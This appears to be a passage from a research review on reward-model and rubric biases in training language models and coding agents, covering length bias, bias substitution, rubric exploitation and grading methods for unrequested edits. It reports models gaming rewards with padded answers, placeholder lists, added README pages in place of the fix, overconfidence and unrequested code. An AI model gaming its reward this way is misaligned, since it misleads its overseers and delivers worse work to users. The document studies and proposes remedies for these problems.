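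| Version of FsfairX | Better answer is more elaborately styled | Better answer is more plainly styled | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons held at typical values | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Removing the estimated effect left overall accuracy almost unchanged but moved the errors from one kind of pair to the other. For patches, this would mean that reward models overlook bloat less often but overlook a needed second fix more often, or the reverse. The neuron method avoided this trade-off on FsfairX, largely because it changed very little.

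Fein and colleagues also intervene inside the model, but along a single direction. They average the model's internal state over wordy correct solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the difference to a length of one, which gives a direction p. For each new answer with internal state h, they remove the part that lies along p before computing the score:

h_new = h − (p·h)p

This narrowed the gap between concise and wordy solutions, both in models that favored length and in models that penalized it, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It was much less effective for sycophancy, which apparently doesn't correspond to a single direction.

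### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Even a correction that removes one bias completely can strengthen the effect of another. For example, the earlier score could become r = q + 0.5e + 0.3f, where f is how confident the agent's closing summary sounds. If f is also worthless and independent of the other terms, the highest-scoring of 16 patches gains 0.46 standard deviations of f. If the developer removes extent from the score, that gain rises to 0.51, because f now accounts for more of the differences in score. Quality also rises, from 1.53 to 1.69, so the correction is worth making. But a developer who measured only the size of the patches wouldn't notice that the summaries had become more confident.

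Lamparth and colleagues call the harmful version of this "reward bias substitution" and produced it in an experiment. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a recent Skywork reward model, with or without a penalty for each token. Under the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy.

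Their explanation is that expressions of doubt take up words and reward models tend to score them poorly. Fein and colleagues found such a bias in all five reward models they tested, whose accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Overconfidence may not explain all of the accuracy lost in the shorter answers, which may also have left the model less room to work out a fact before stating it.

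The usual tests don't reveal such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof uses four starting models with the same test data and the same corrected reward, yet training leads to a different outcome for each. A developer therefore has to compare the answers of models trained on the original reward with those of models trained on the corrected one, and to track other features as well as length. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to establish success by this standard.

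They also retested an existing length correction on five reward models. Across one set of prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models now tended to give higher scores to shorter ones, and in three the correlation was stronger than before. Developers choose among answers to the same prompt, so the second result is the one that would affect training.

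Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier side effect that appeared when other researchers retrained FsfairX to remove several biases. The new version chose bold text less often (77.5% of the time, down from 95.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%). *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes reward models that preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Corrections tested in advance often failed once reinforcement learning began, so the developers monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the model being trained started to exploit it.

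### Code and agents' trajectories

In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) ran the cleanest test on code. They took 353 short programming problems, each with a correct solution and a version containing one small bug. They then added comments and documentation to both, without changing how the programs ran, and scored all four versions with a small public reward model based on DeBERTa.

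Adding comments raised the reward model's score by 0.083 for correct code and 0.154 for buggy code. Without comments, correct code scored 0.158 higher than buggy code, so adding comments to the buggy code made up almost all of the difference. The model scored an uncommented correct solution higher than a commented buggy one only 50.7% of the time. When the task was to cube the numbers in a list, a commented program that raised them to the fourth power scored −0.955, while a correct one without comments scored −0.984.

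The result doesn't hold for all reward models. A larger model from the same family gave commented code lower scores. Fein and colleagues' older model, which favored wordy math solutions, is also from this family, so a bias in one kind of work may not appear in another. In three tests of current AI judges on code, Weon and Kang found no linear relation between these formatting features and the scores.

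Correcting for length alone made the small model worse, with documentation raising the score of correct code by 0.62 instead of 0.08. The model had been rewarding full descriptions of a function but penalizing a single bare comment line, and no adjustment based on length could fix both. A correction using several features brought the effects of documentation close to zero. On three other styles of comment, it overcorrected for one, reduced the bias for another and increased it for the third.

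*CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model built for code and analyzes its errors. In 347 groups of attempts, the highest-scoring program failed its tests. These programs were 28% longer than the highest-scoring programs that passed. In another 166 groups, the lowest-scoring response was correct, and these responses were half as long as the incorrect responses that scored lowest in their groups. The model's developers conclude that it partly uses length as a sign of quality. But the compared programs solve different problems, and hard problems tend to require longer programs and produce more failures. Comparing long and short programs for the same problem would separate the two explanations.

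The closest evidence for agents comes from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which an agent uses tools such as search services. The best conventional reward model picked the better trajectory 69.2% of the time, and the best AI judge did so 70.0% of the time. Both kinds of evaluator did worse on long trajectories, and several fell below chance on those beyond 32,000 tokens.

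One group of tasks includes requests that the available tools couldn't help with. Wang and colleagues report that judges often marked down a direct answer and rewarded an agent that made unnecessary tool calls, which they call "effort bias". The preferred and rejected trajectories in this group were almost equally long on average, so longer trajectories weren't generally the wrong choice. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this error occurred or whether it was more common in reward models or in AI judges. An unnecessary search is also milder than patch B's rename, because it leaves the user nothing to maintain.

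Process reward models score each step of a solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a strong length bias in these models. If they show the same bias when scoring agents' work, they could favor longer explanations at each step, even if the final patch stays small.

None of these studies adds a working but unrequested feature to a patch and measures how the reward changes. The same edited versions of patch A proposed for testing AI judges would work for this test, which would be easy to run because a reward model can score each version directly.

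## Training against checklists that count covered points

Developers can also train a model without a learned reward model, by having an AI judge check each output against a rubric and using the points it awards as the reward. Anyone can read the criteria, which should make it easier to notice when they reward the wrong thing. But in two studies from 2026, small models trained this way wrote medical answers that covered more points but were several times longer and worse by other measures. One team attributes this to what the rubrics leave out, the other to adding up the points. Both studies are about text answers. Researchers also train agents on rubrics, but tests of whether this makes agents do more unrequested work are hard to find.

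### How an easy point replaces a hard one

The usual reward is the share of the available points that an output earns:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Each s is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is the criterion's weight.

Suppose a rubric for the date parser has ten criteria worth one point each. Only one checks that `05/11/2026` returns 5 November. The others cover extras such as tests, a README page, validation and comments. A patch that fixes the date and meets five other criteria scores 6 out of 10, but so does a patch that leaves the date wrong and meets six others, because a README page earns as many points as the fix. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests calculating how much of its score a response keeps if it fails an essential requirement and satisfies everything else,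 which is 90% for this rubric.

Training makes this worse because some points are much easier to earn than others. Suppose an agent fixes the date in 30% of its attempts and writes a README page in 20%. Always writing the page would add 0.08 to its average reward, while always fixing the date would add 0.07. The page is also far easier to learn. Both studies use GRPO, which samples several outputs for one request and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If no attempt in a group fixes the date, the attempts with a README page still score higher and become more probable.

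Giving the date more weight helps, but doesn't stop an agent from trading it for easier points. If the date is worth five points, five easy points make up for losing them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that overlapping criteria also credit the same property more than once, as would happen if one required a test and another required a test file.

### When the judge gives points it shouldn't

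In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions and, in separate runs, science questions. Each question had its own rubric from the RubricHub collection. The researchers used two AI judges, which they call verifiers, to apply the rubrics during training: a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

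With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. To measure the difference, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject)/(weight of all newly credited criteria)

With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the new points were ones that no panel judge would have given. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the weak-verifier medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again rose by about 25 percentage points.

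The verifiers made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal shares. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. For example, if a criterion asked for a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, a judge of patch B who gave the point for any test would be making the first kind of mistake.

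The panel can be wrong too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel's members scored 79 to 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap of a few points on ordinary answers was enough to cause trouble because training makes the answers that a judge overrates more common.

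Judges can also have biases unrelated to the criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such failures in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise.

### When the judge is right and the answer is still worse

A better verifier did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When the three panel judges applied the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three judges compared the answers without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

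| Quality, judged without a rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges had no rubric for these ratings, but their prompt asked them to rate conciseness and said that a response listing many items but getting several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions may have favored the original model in the overall scores. They don't account for the trained model's lower rating for factual correctness, although that rating depended on the number of errors in an answer, and a longer answer can contain more. As the trained model's answers met more of the criteria that ask for content, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise, but the share of claims that were incorrect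 did not.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the reversal because they covered what to include much more than what to avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about errors or unwanted content that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

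Not all presence criteria are easy to meet. Criteria that require a specific statement, such as how plasma volume changes during pregnancy, carry about half of the total weight, and those that only require mentioning a topic carry just 3.3%. But answers improved more on the easier points. The share of safety disclaimers they included rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for specific statements.

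The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Among 718 conversations in which neither kind of judging ended in a tie, the judges without rubrics preferred the original model in 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker result to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, 22.5% of which, by weight, concern errors or unwanted content. However, the model was trained on the RubricHub rubrics and these judges saw no rubric, so the difference more likely comes from HealthBench's questions, which also drew shorter answers from the trained model.

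With the strong verifier, the overall rating fell less in science (0.31) than in medicine (0.95), according to GPT-5.4 alone. The researchers ran each setup only once and did not test whether changing the mix of criteria removed the harm, so the imbalance is a plausible but unproven cause.

### More coverage, less appropriate advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal but keeps the criteria fixed and changes how their points are combined. Its main experiments used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, also trained on medical rubrics from RubricHub. The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, which physicians had agreed on, for whether the response makes the right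 decision for this user.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model twice the size showed the same pattern. In one test, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that a referral to emergency care shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care, so the appropriateness score already penalizes some kinds of excess.

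The fall in appropriateness is well supported, but its exact size isn't, because it depends heavily on which model scores the answers. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with individual physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), though it fell furthest short of their agreement on criteria about how complex a response should be. Appropriateness fell by 28 points under this judge, but by only 8 under a judge from the same family as the one used in training. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores throughout, but its scores also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4.

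### Seeing the incentive before training

The researchers also examined the reward without training anything. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions in ways that resembled what trained models do, and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3, because no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, and a harmless paraphrase raised it by about as much (1.1). An answer could therefore lose its key recommendation, gain a medical term, and score about six points higher.

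The largest gain came from adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required, which raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and by 10.8 to 18.9 points in the three other domains tested. The judge presumably counted some of this material toward existing criteria. When the main judge checked whether the edited answers contained only useful material, the pass rate fell by 25 to 38 percentage points, depending on the domain. The increase in reward is the most direct evidence in either study that a rubric can reward unrequested additions, including correct ones.

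### Why shorter answers did not help

The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times the original's 3,000, so length could explain its appropriateness score of 26.0. The researchers trained another version with half the maximum length. Its answers were 42% shorter, but its appropriateness score was barely higher, at 27.1.

Lowering the length limit doesn't change how many points each criterion is worth. A shorter response still gets as many points for a reminder to drink water as for the correct decision about urgent care, so the scoring gives the model no incentive to cut the reminder first. Similarly, an agent limited to 30 changed lines on the date parser could use them for a README page and leave the bug unfixed.

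The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so the test doesn't show that length is harmless. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model cut the average answer to 4,100 characters and raised appropriateness to 49.3. But coverage was then less than two points higher than the original model's, so the model had learned little of what it was supposed to learn from the rubrics.

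### Making criteria hold together

The proposed remedy, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

R = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + W_K g_K)/(W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

Each g is 1 if the whole group holds and 0 otherwise, and each W is the sum of the weights in the group.

Suppose four of the ten criteria for the date parser concern correct behavior, three documentation and three validation. A patch with the wrong date can now score at most 0.6 instead of 0.9, because it loses all the credit for the first group. A README page earns nothing if the rest of the documentation is missing. If the agent meets each of the other three criteria for correct behavior 90% of the time, and these successes are independent, each percentage point added to its chance of fixing the date raises its expected score by 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 points on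 a 100-point scale, compared with 0.1 under the ordinary sum.

A language model also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description ending in a failure clause, a condition that makes the answer fail the whole group regardless of what else it contains. The AI judge reads the description and gives the group one verdict. In a published example about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups. An answer fails the group on urgent care if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

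The table compares the medical results, which are averages over three training runs for every model except the original. The scope criterion in two of the rows is that the answer should address what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the user.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
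| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Points added up, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Points added up, critical criteria given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Points added up, plus a scope criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
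| ProRubric, plus a scope criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points and had higher coverage than the ordinary sum. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, so most of the gain doesn't depend on those clauses.

Giving partial credit for each group worked just as well as scoring the groups strictly, and so did asking the judge for a single score for the whole checklist. The strictness may therefore not be what helps. The researchers conclude only that it helps to avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results.

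ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the original model's and much less appropriate. One reason is that points still add up across groups, so complete documentation can partly make up for a wrong date. The failure clauses in the car accident example also mostly penalize omissions, such as a missing type of scan or closing summary, and don't discourage unrequested material. A failure clause for the date parser would discourage the rename only if it penalized changes to unrelated code.

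### A faulty sum or missing criteria?

The results in the table support both Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its explanation as an alternative because changing only how points were combined reduced the harm. But adding the scope criterion to the ordinary sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Combining the scope criterion with ProRubric raised it to 43.1, more than either did alone. The rubrics evidently lacked something important, and adding up the points made the consequences worse.

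The scope criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, which is unusually heavy given that the medical rubrics averaged around 30 criteria. It also requires nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method. The training judge applied it poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the original model's answers that the training judge had failed on this criterion, and rated 52% of the failures unwarranted. The criterion still improved the trained model, so a noisy penalty may be better than none.

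When checklists are used only to evaluate answers, not to train models, the choice of criteria seems to matter more than how they are combined. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports that changing the weights or arranging the criteria in a hierarchy brought no consistent improvement when the criteria stayed the same. This doesn't contradict the training result, because a flaw in how the scores are added up may hardly matter for ordinary answers but matter a great deal once a model has learned to exploit it. The study also didn't test groups of criteria that must all be met.

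*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs rubric writers not to rely only on criteria that check whether an answer mentions something. Other developers change how the scores for each criterion are combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that drops to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion, so extra README pages could not make up for a wrong date. But a model that almost always fails such a criterion can get zero for every attempt and have nothing to learn from. Something similar happened when the ProRubric researchers put all criteria in one group, and every answer got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers.

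In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random part of each rubric at every training step. With the full rubric, a model's medical score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Late in training, its answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. On average, the method doesn't change the trade-off between easy and hard points, but the same trick no longer reliably earns points at every step.

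### Where the harm was smaller or did not appear

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports harm in three of the four domains it compares. It uses the same four general criteria in each, including whether an answer deals with the main request first and contains only material that helps. Under the ordinary sum, the score on these criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

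The researchers also had two AI judges compare answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the original model to the one trained on the ordinary sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges almost completely disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro strongly preferred the trained model's answers. But in a separate check for whether answers contained only useful material, it passed at most 1% of the trained model's answers, compared with 35–42% of the original model's. It apparently detected the excess but gave more weight to completeness. A judge like this could prefer patch B even after detecting that nobody had asked for the README page.

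The judge may be right to favor completeness, because people often want complete research answers. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the ordinary sum (61.1 against 62.9). The ProRubric model's answers sometimes left out less common methods that the other model listed.

Grouping was also less effective in science. Changing only how points were combined recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. The science criteria tend to require derivations, so naming an item earned nothing, but adding substance still earned points. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

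Training on the answers a rubric scores highest can also work without reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained the original model to imitate answers that had each scored best among six samples, its medical appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3. RubricHub supplied those answers, so the gain may partly reflect the quality of its samples. Still, the result suggests that the harm comes more from repeatedly optimizing against the rubric than from using it to select answers.

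### Rewarding caution makes models leave things out

If rewarding coverage leads to excess, a developer might reward only the absence of mistakes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested this with long factual answers. One reward gave an answer full credit if a supplied document or general knowledge supported every factual sentence, and no credit otherwise. Another depended only on how many checklist points the answer covered. A third combined support (50%), coverage (40%), and whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the original model (10%).

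| Reward for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The model rewarded only for support made fewer claims and covered fewer of the required points. The model rewarded only for coverage more than doubled its number of claims, and fewer than one in ten of its answers were fully supported.

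The loss of coverage was probably smaller than the averages suggest. About 70% of the drop comes from one of the four benchmarks, in which models answer questions about people from memory. Coverage on that benchmark fell sharply under every reward, including the one for coverage. On the other three benchmarks, the support-only reward lowered average coverage from about 48% to 43%. The evidence is clearer for a second model, with eight billion parameters. The same reward lowered its coverage on all four benchmarks and cut the number of factual sentences it wrote by more than half.

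A coding agent could respond in the same way to a reward that punished every unnecessary change. It would submit patch A even if a second function had the same bug, because changing that function would risk a penalty. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains tool-using agents for safety, includes a penalty in its reward for leaving out reasoning, a related shortcut that an agent might take to avoid breaking a safety rule.

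Wang, Yang and colleagues argue against all-or-nothing rules, while ProRubric relies on them within each group. The support-only reward depends only on whether anything in the answer is wrong, so leaving something out never lowers it. A ProRubric group usually includes required content, so an answer that omits it gets no credit for that group. A rule against unrequested changes should therefore be less likely to encourage omissions if it is grouped with a requirement to fix every instance of the bug.

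### Rubric training for agents

The two main studies trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to write single answers, so their results may not generalize well to the largest models or to agents. An agent can run its tests and read the result, so it may earn the hard point more easily than a small model can reach a correct medical decision. But agents also have more ways to earn easy points, since they can add files as well as paragraphs.

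*Agent-R²* (2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter agent to produce office files, with an AI judge scoring the finished files against a rubric and reference files. The reward depends only on the outcome, so an unrequested change elsewhere in the user's folder could go unnoticed. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that research agents trained with learned rubrics wrote more comprehensive reports and followed instructions better. However, a comprehensive report can still contain sections that nobody wanted.

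Some designs might limit the problem. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) derives the research question and its rubric from the same evidence, which should reduce the number of criteria that go beyond the question. For software agents, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) allows criteria about which code should change and how many steps the agent should take, so an agent can earn points for restraint. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses rubrics to select the runs on which a software agent trains and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. If the imitation result from medicine carries over, selecting runs may be safer than optimizing the score directly.

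A direct test would be to train two copies of a coding agent on the same bug fixes, one with a rubric that adds up ten separate points and the other with a version that groups them. Researchers would then count wrong fixes and unrequested changes separately. Grouping should make the agent less likely to make up for a wrong date by adding a README page. But once the date is right, adding the page loses no points under either version and may still earn some, so the number of unrequested changes might not fall unless the rubric also penalized them.

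## Grading methods that charge agents for unrequested work

A reward can penalize unrequested work only if a grader can recognize it. Researchers have tried comparing a patch with the smallest possible fix, undoing parts of it to see whether the tests fail, and checking an agent's actions against a list of forbidden ones. In small experiments, penalizing large edits made patches smaller without making them less likely to work. But each method sometimes flags needed work as excess, and the consequences of that error depend on the design. The experiments with known smallest fixes use models that repair single functions, while most of the other evidence comes from agents.

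### Comparing a patch with the smallest fix

Zhu and colleagues knew the smallest fix for each bug because they had created the bugs themselves. They took 400 short Python problems with working solutions and changed one or two details in each solution, such as a comparison sign or the end of a range. They kept a broken program only if it failed the problem's tests. Reversing the change is then a fix that works, and in half of the tasks it takes a single token. They measure over-editing as the distance a model moves beyond that fix:

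excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the broken program, G is the known fix, and M is the model's version. The distance d between two programs, ignoring comments, is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

Suppose the faulty date parser has 40 tokens and patch B's validation adds 20. Patch A replaces one token, the format string, so its distance is 1/40 = 0.025 and its excess is zero. Patch B makes the same replacement and adds the validation, so its distance is 21/60 = 0.35 and its excess is 0.325. The README page and the tests are outside the function, so they don't affect the score.

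The formula also counts a different but equally reasonable fix as excess. In an audit of 100 working repairs with high excess, an annotator found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the clear cases and considered the rest valid alternatives. A grader that penalized all of these repairs would be wrong in 17.7% of the clear cases.

An AI model sorted 530 working repairs with especially high excess by what they contained. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the problem from scratch instead of patching the existing code, 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, and 24% added features such as plots. Many did several of these things. Patch B's validation would count as both a broad check and a change to the function's outputs or side effects.

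The simplest remedy is the instruction mentioned earlier to keep as much of the original code as possible, which needs no grader. It lowered average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of model and settings, and also raised the share of repairs that worked by 2.3 percentage points.

### Undoing one block at a time

Ordinary bugs don't come with a known smallest fix, so Goel and colleagues test the parts of a finished patch instead. They split it into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undo one block while leaving the others in place, and rerun the task's tests. If the tests now fail, the block was needed:

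n(u) = 1 − O(patch without block u)

NP = (n(u₁) + n(u₂) + … + n(u_k))/k

O is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, so n(u) is 1 for a needed block. Necessity precision (NP) is the share of the patch's k blocks that are needed.

In their example, `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`, and an agent's patch contains the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. Of these four changes, only the fix makes the test fail when undone, so NP is 1/4.

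Patch B is harder to grade. Its code has six blocks: the format string, the validation, the helper function's new name, and one update in each of the three files that call it. If the tests check only the date, they still pass without the validation, so the validation counts as unneeded. But undoing the new name by itself breaks all three files, and undoing one update breaks that file. If the tests run all three files, the entire rename counts as needed and patch B scores 5/6. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that undoing blocks one at a time can mislead when changes depend on each other.

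The validation could also count as needed if it were written right beside the format string, because changes separated by no more than one unchanged line form a single block. An agent trained to raise its NP could learn to put its additions next to the fix.

The method can also penalize thoroughness. If a patch fixes a second function with the same bug and no test covers that function, the second fix counts as unneeded.

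### Agents' patches against developers' patches

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful patches by 18 models and to human developers' patches. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But 61% of the extra edits were tests, 13% documentation and only 21% code. The comparison also counts only the developers' source code changes, not the tests they wrote for their fixes. If only code is counted, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developers did.

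On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are longer and involve building features, 58% of the extra edits were code. The share of needed code there was similar for agents (79.7%) and developers (78.5%). Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between success and the share of needed code).

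These figures depend on the tests, which may miss behavior that matters. For a stricter check, Goel and colleagues had an AI model write short programs that exercised the blocks classed as unneeded based on the tests. They ran these programs on the full patch, on the patch with the block undone, and on the developer's version. If undoing a block changed the behavior and the developer's version behaved like the full patch, they now counted the block as needed. The share of needed code rose to 97.0% for developers but only to 92.5% for agents, so agents went from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind.

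The stricter check favors developers because it uses their patches as the standard. A developer's block that changes behavior will nearly always match that standard, while an agent's sensible but different handling of an empty string won't. When any change in behavior counted as needed, agents were 0.8 points ahead. The data therefore don't establish that agents write more unneeded code than developers, but they do show that line counts greatly exaggerate the difference on SWE-bench Verified.

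Undoing a block of code that the tests don't need usually changed the program's behavior. In 44.6% of all cases, the developer's version behaved as if the block weren't there, so these blocks are the most likely to add unrequested behavior. A reviewer can't safely skip them just because the tests pass without them.

Goel and colleagues have not yet compared these verdicts with human reviewers' opinions. As a partial substitute, they checked whether unneeded blocks tended to lie outside the functions the developer had changed. The necessity test predicted this moderately well, scoring 0.718 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Block size scored 0.478, so a grader that penalized agents by size alone would often penalize the wrong code.

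Counting tests as unneeded would be a worse mistake. With tests counted that way, GPT-6.1 Sol's NP is 27.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's is 84.8%, a gap that mostly reflects how many tests each model writes. On code alone, the scores are 88.7% and 92.9%. A developer who rewarded the overall score would mainly teach agents to write fewer tests, yet the tests that agents added or strengthened caught 22.7% of the planted bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed.

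### Charging by the size of the edit

Zhu and colleagues turned their measure of excess into a reward for the small Qwen model mentioned earlier. They sampled 16 repairs for each of 4,141 broken programs and scored them as follows:

reward = 0.1 − excess, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

When the training reward penalized excess, 78.2% of the model's repairs worked on 20 kinds of bug it had not seen in training, and the average excess was 0.050. When the reward was for correctness alone, 73.5% worked and the average excess was 0.189. The penalty therefore didn't reduce the success rate in this test.

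The same team also tried teaching restraint without reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Repairs that worked, familiar kinds of bug | Repairs that worked, unfamiliar kinds | Average excess, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 |
| Preferring the smallest working repair to the largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 |
| Reinforcement learning with the charge for excess | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 |

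The model that imitated the known fixes made small edits, but more than half of them failed on unfamiliar bugs. It also lost almost half its score on a general coding benchmark, while the reinforcement-learning model's score barely changed. The second method uses preference pairs, so pairs can teach restraint as well as excess if the labels favor small repairs. Here a program assigned the labels, not people.

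Under this reward, a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failed one. The function in patch B, with an excess of 0.325, would score −0.225, while leaving the bug alone would score −0.2. This matters little in these tasks, where a tiny fix always exists, but on a project where the right fix is a rewrite, a model could learn to do nothing. A test on real Java bugs gave encouraging but weak results. The average edit shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens after training, but the model fixed only about 7% of the bugs both before and after.

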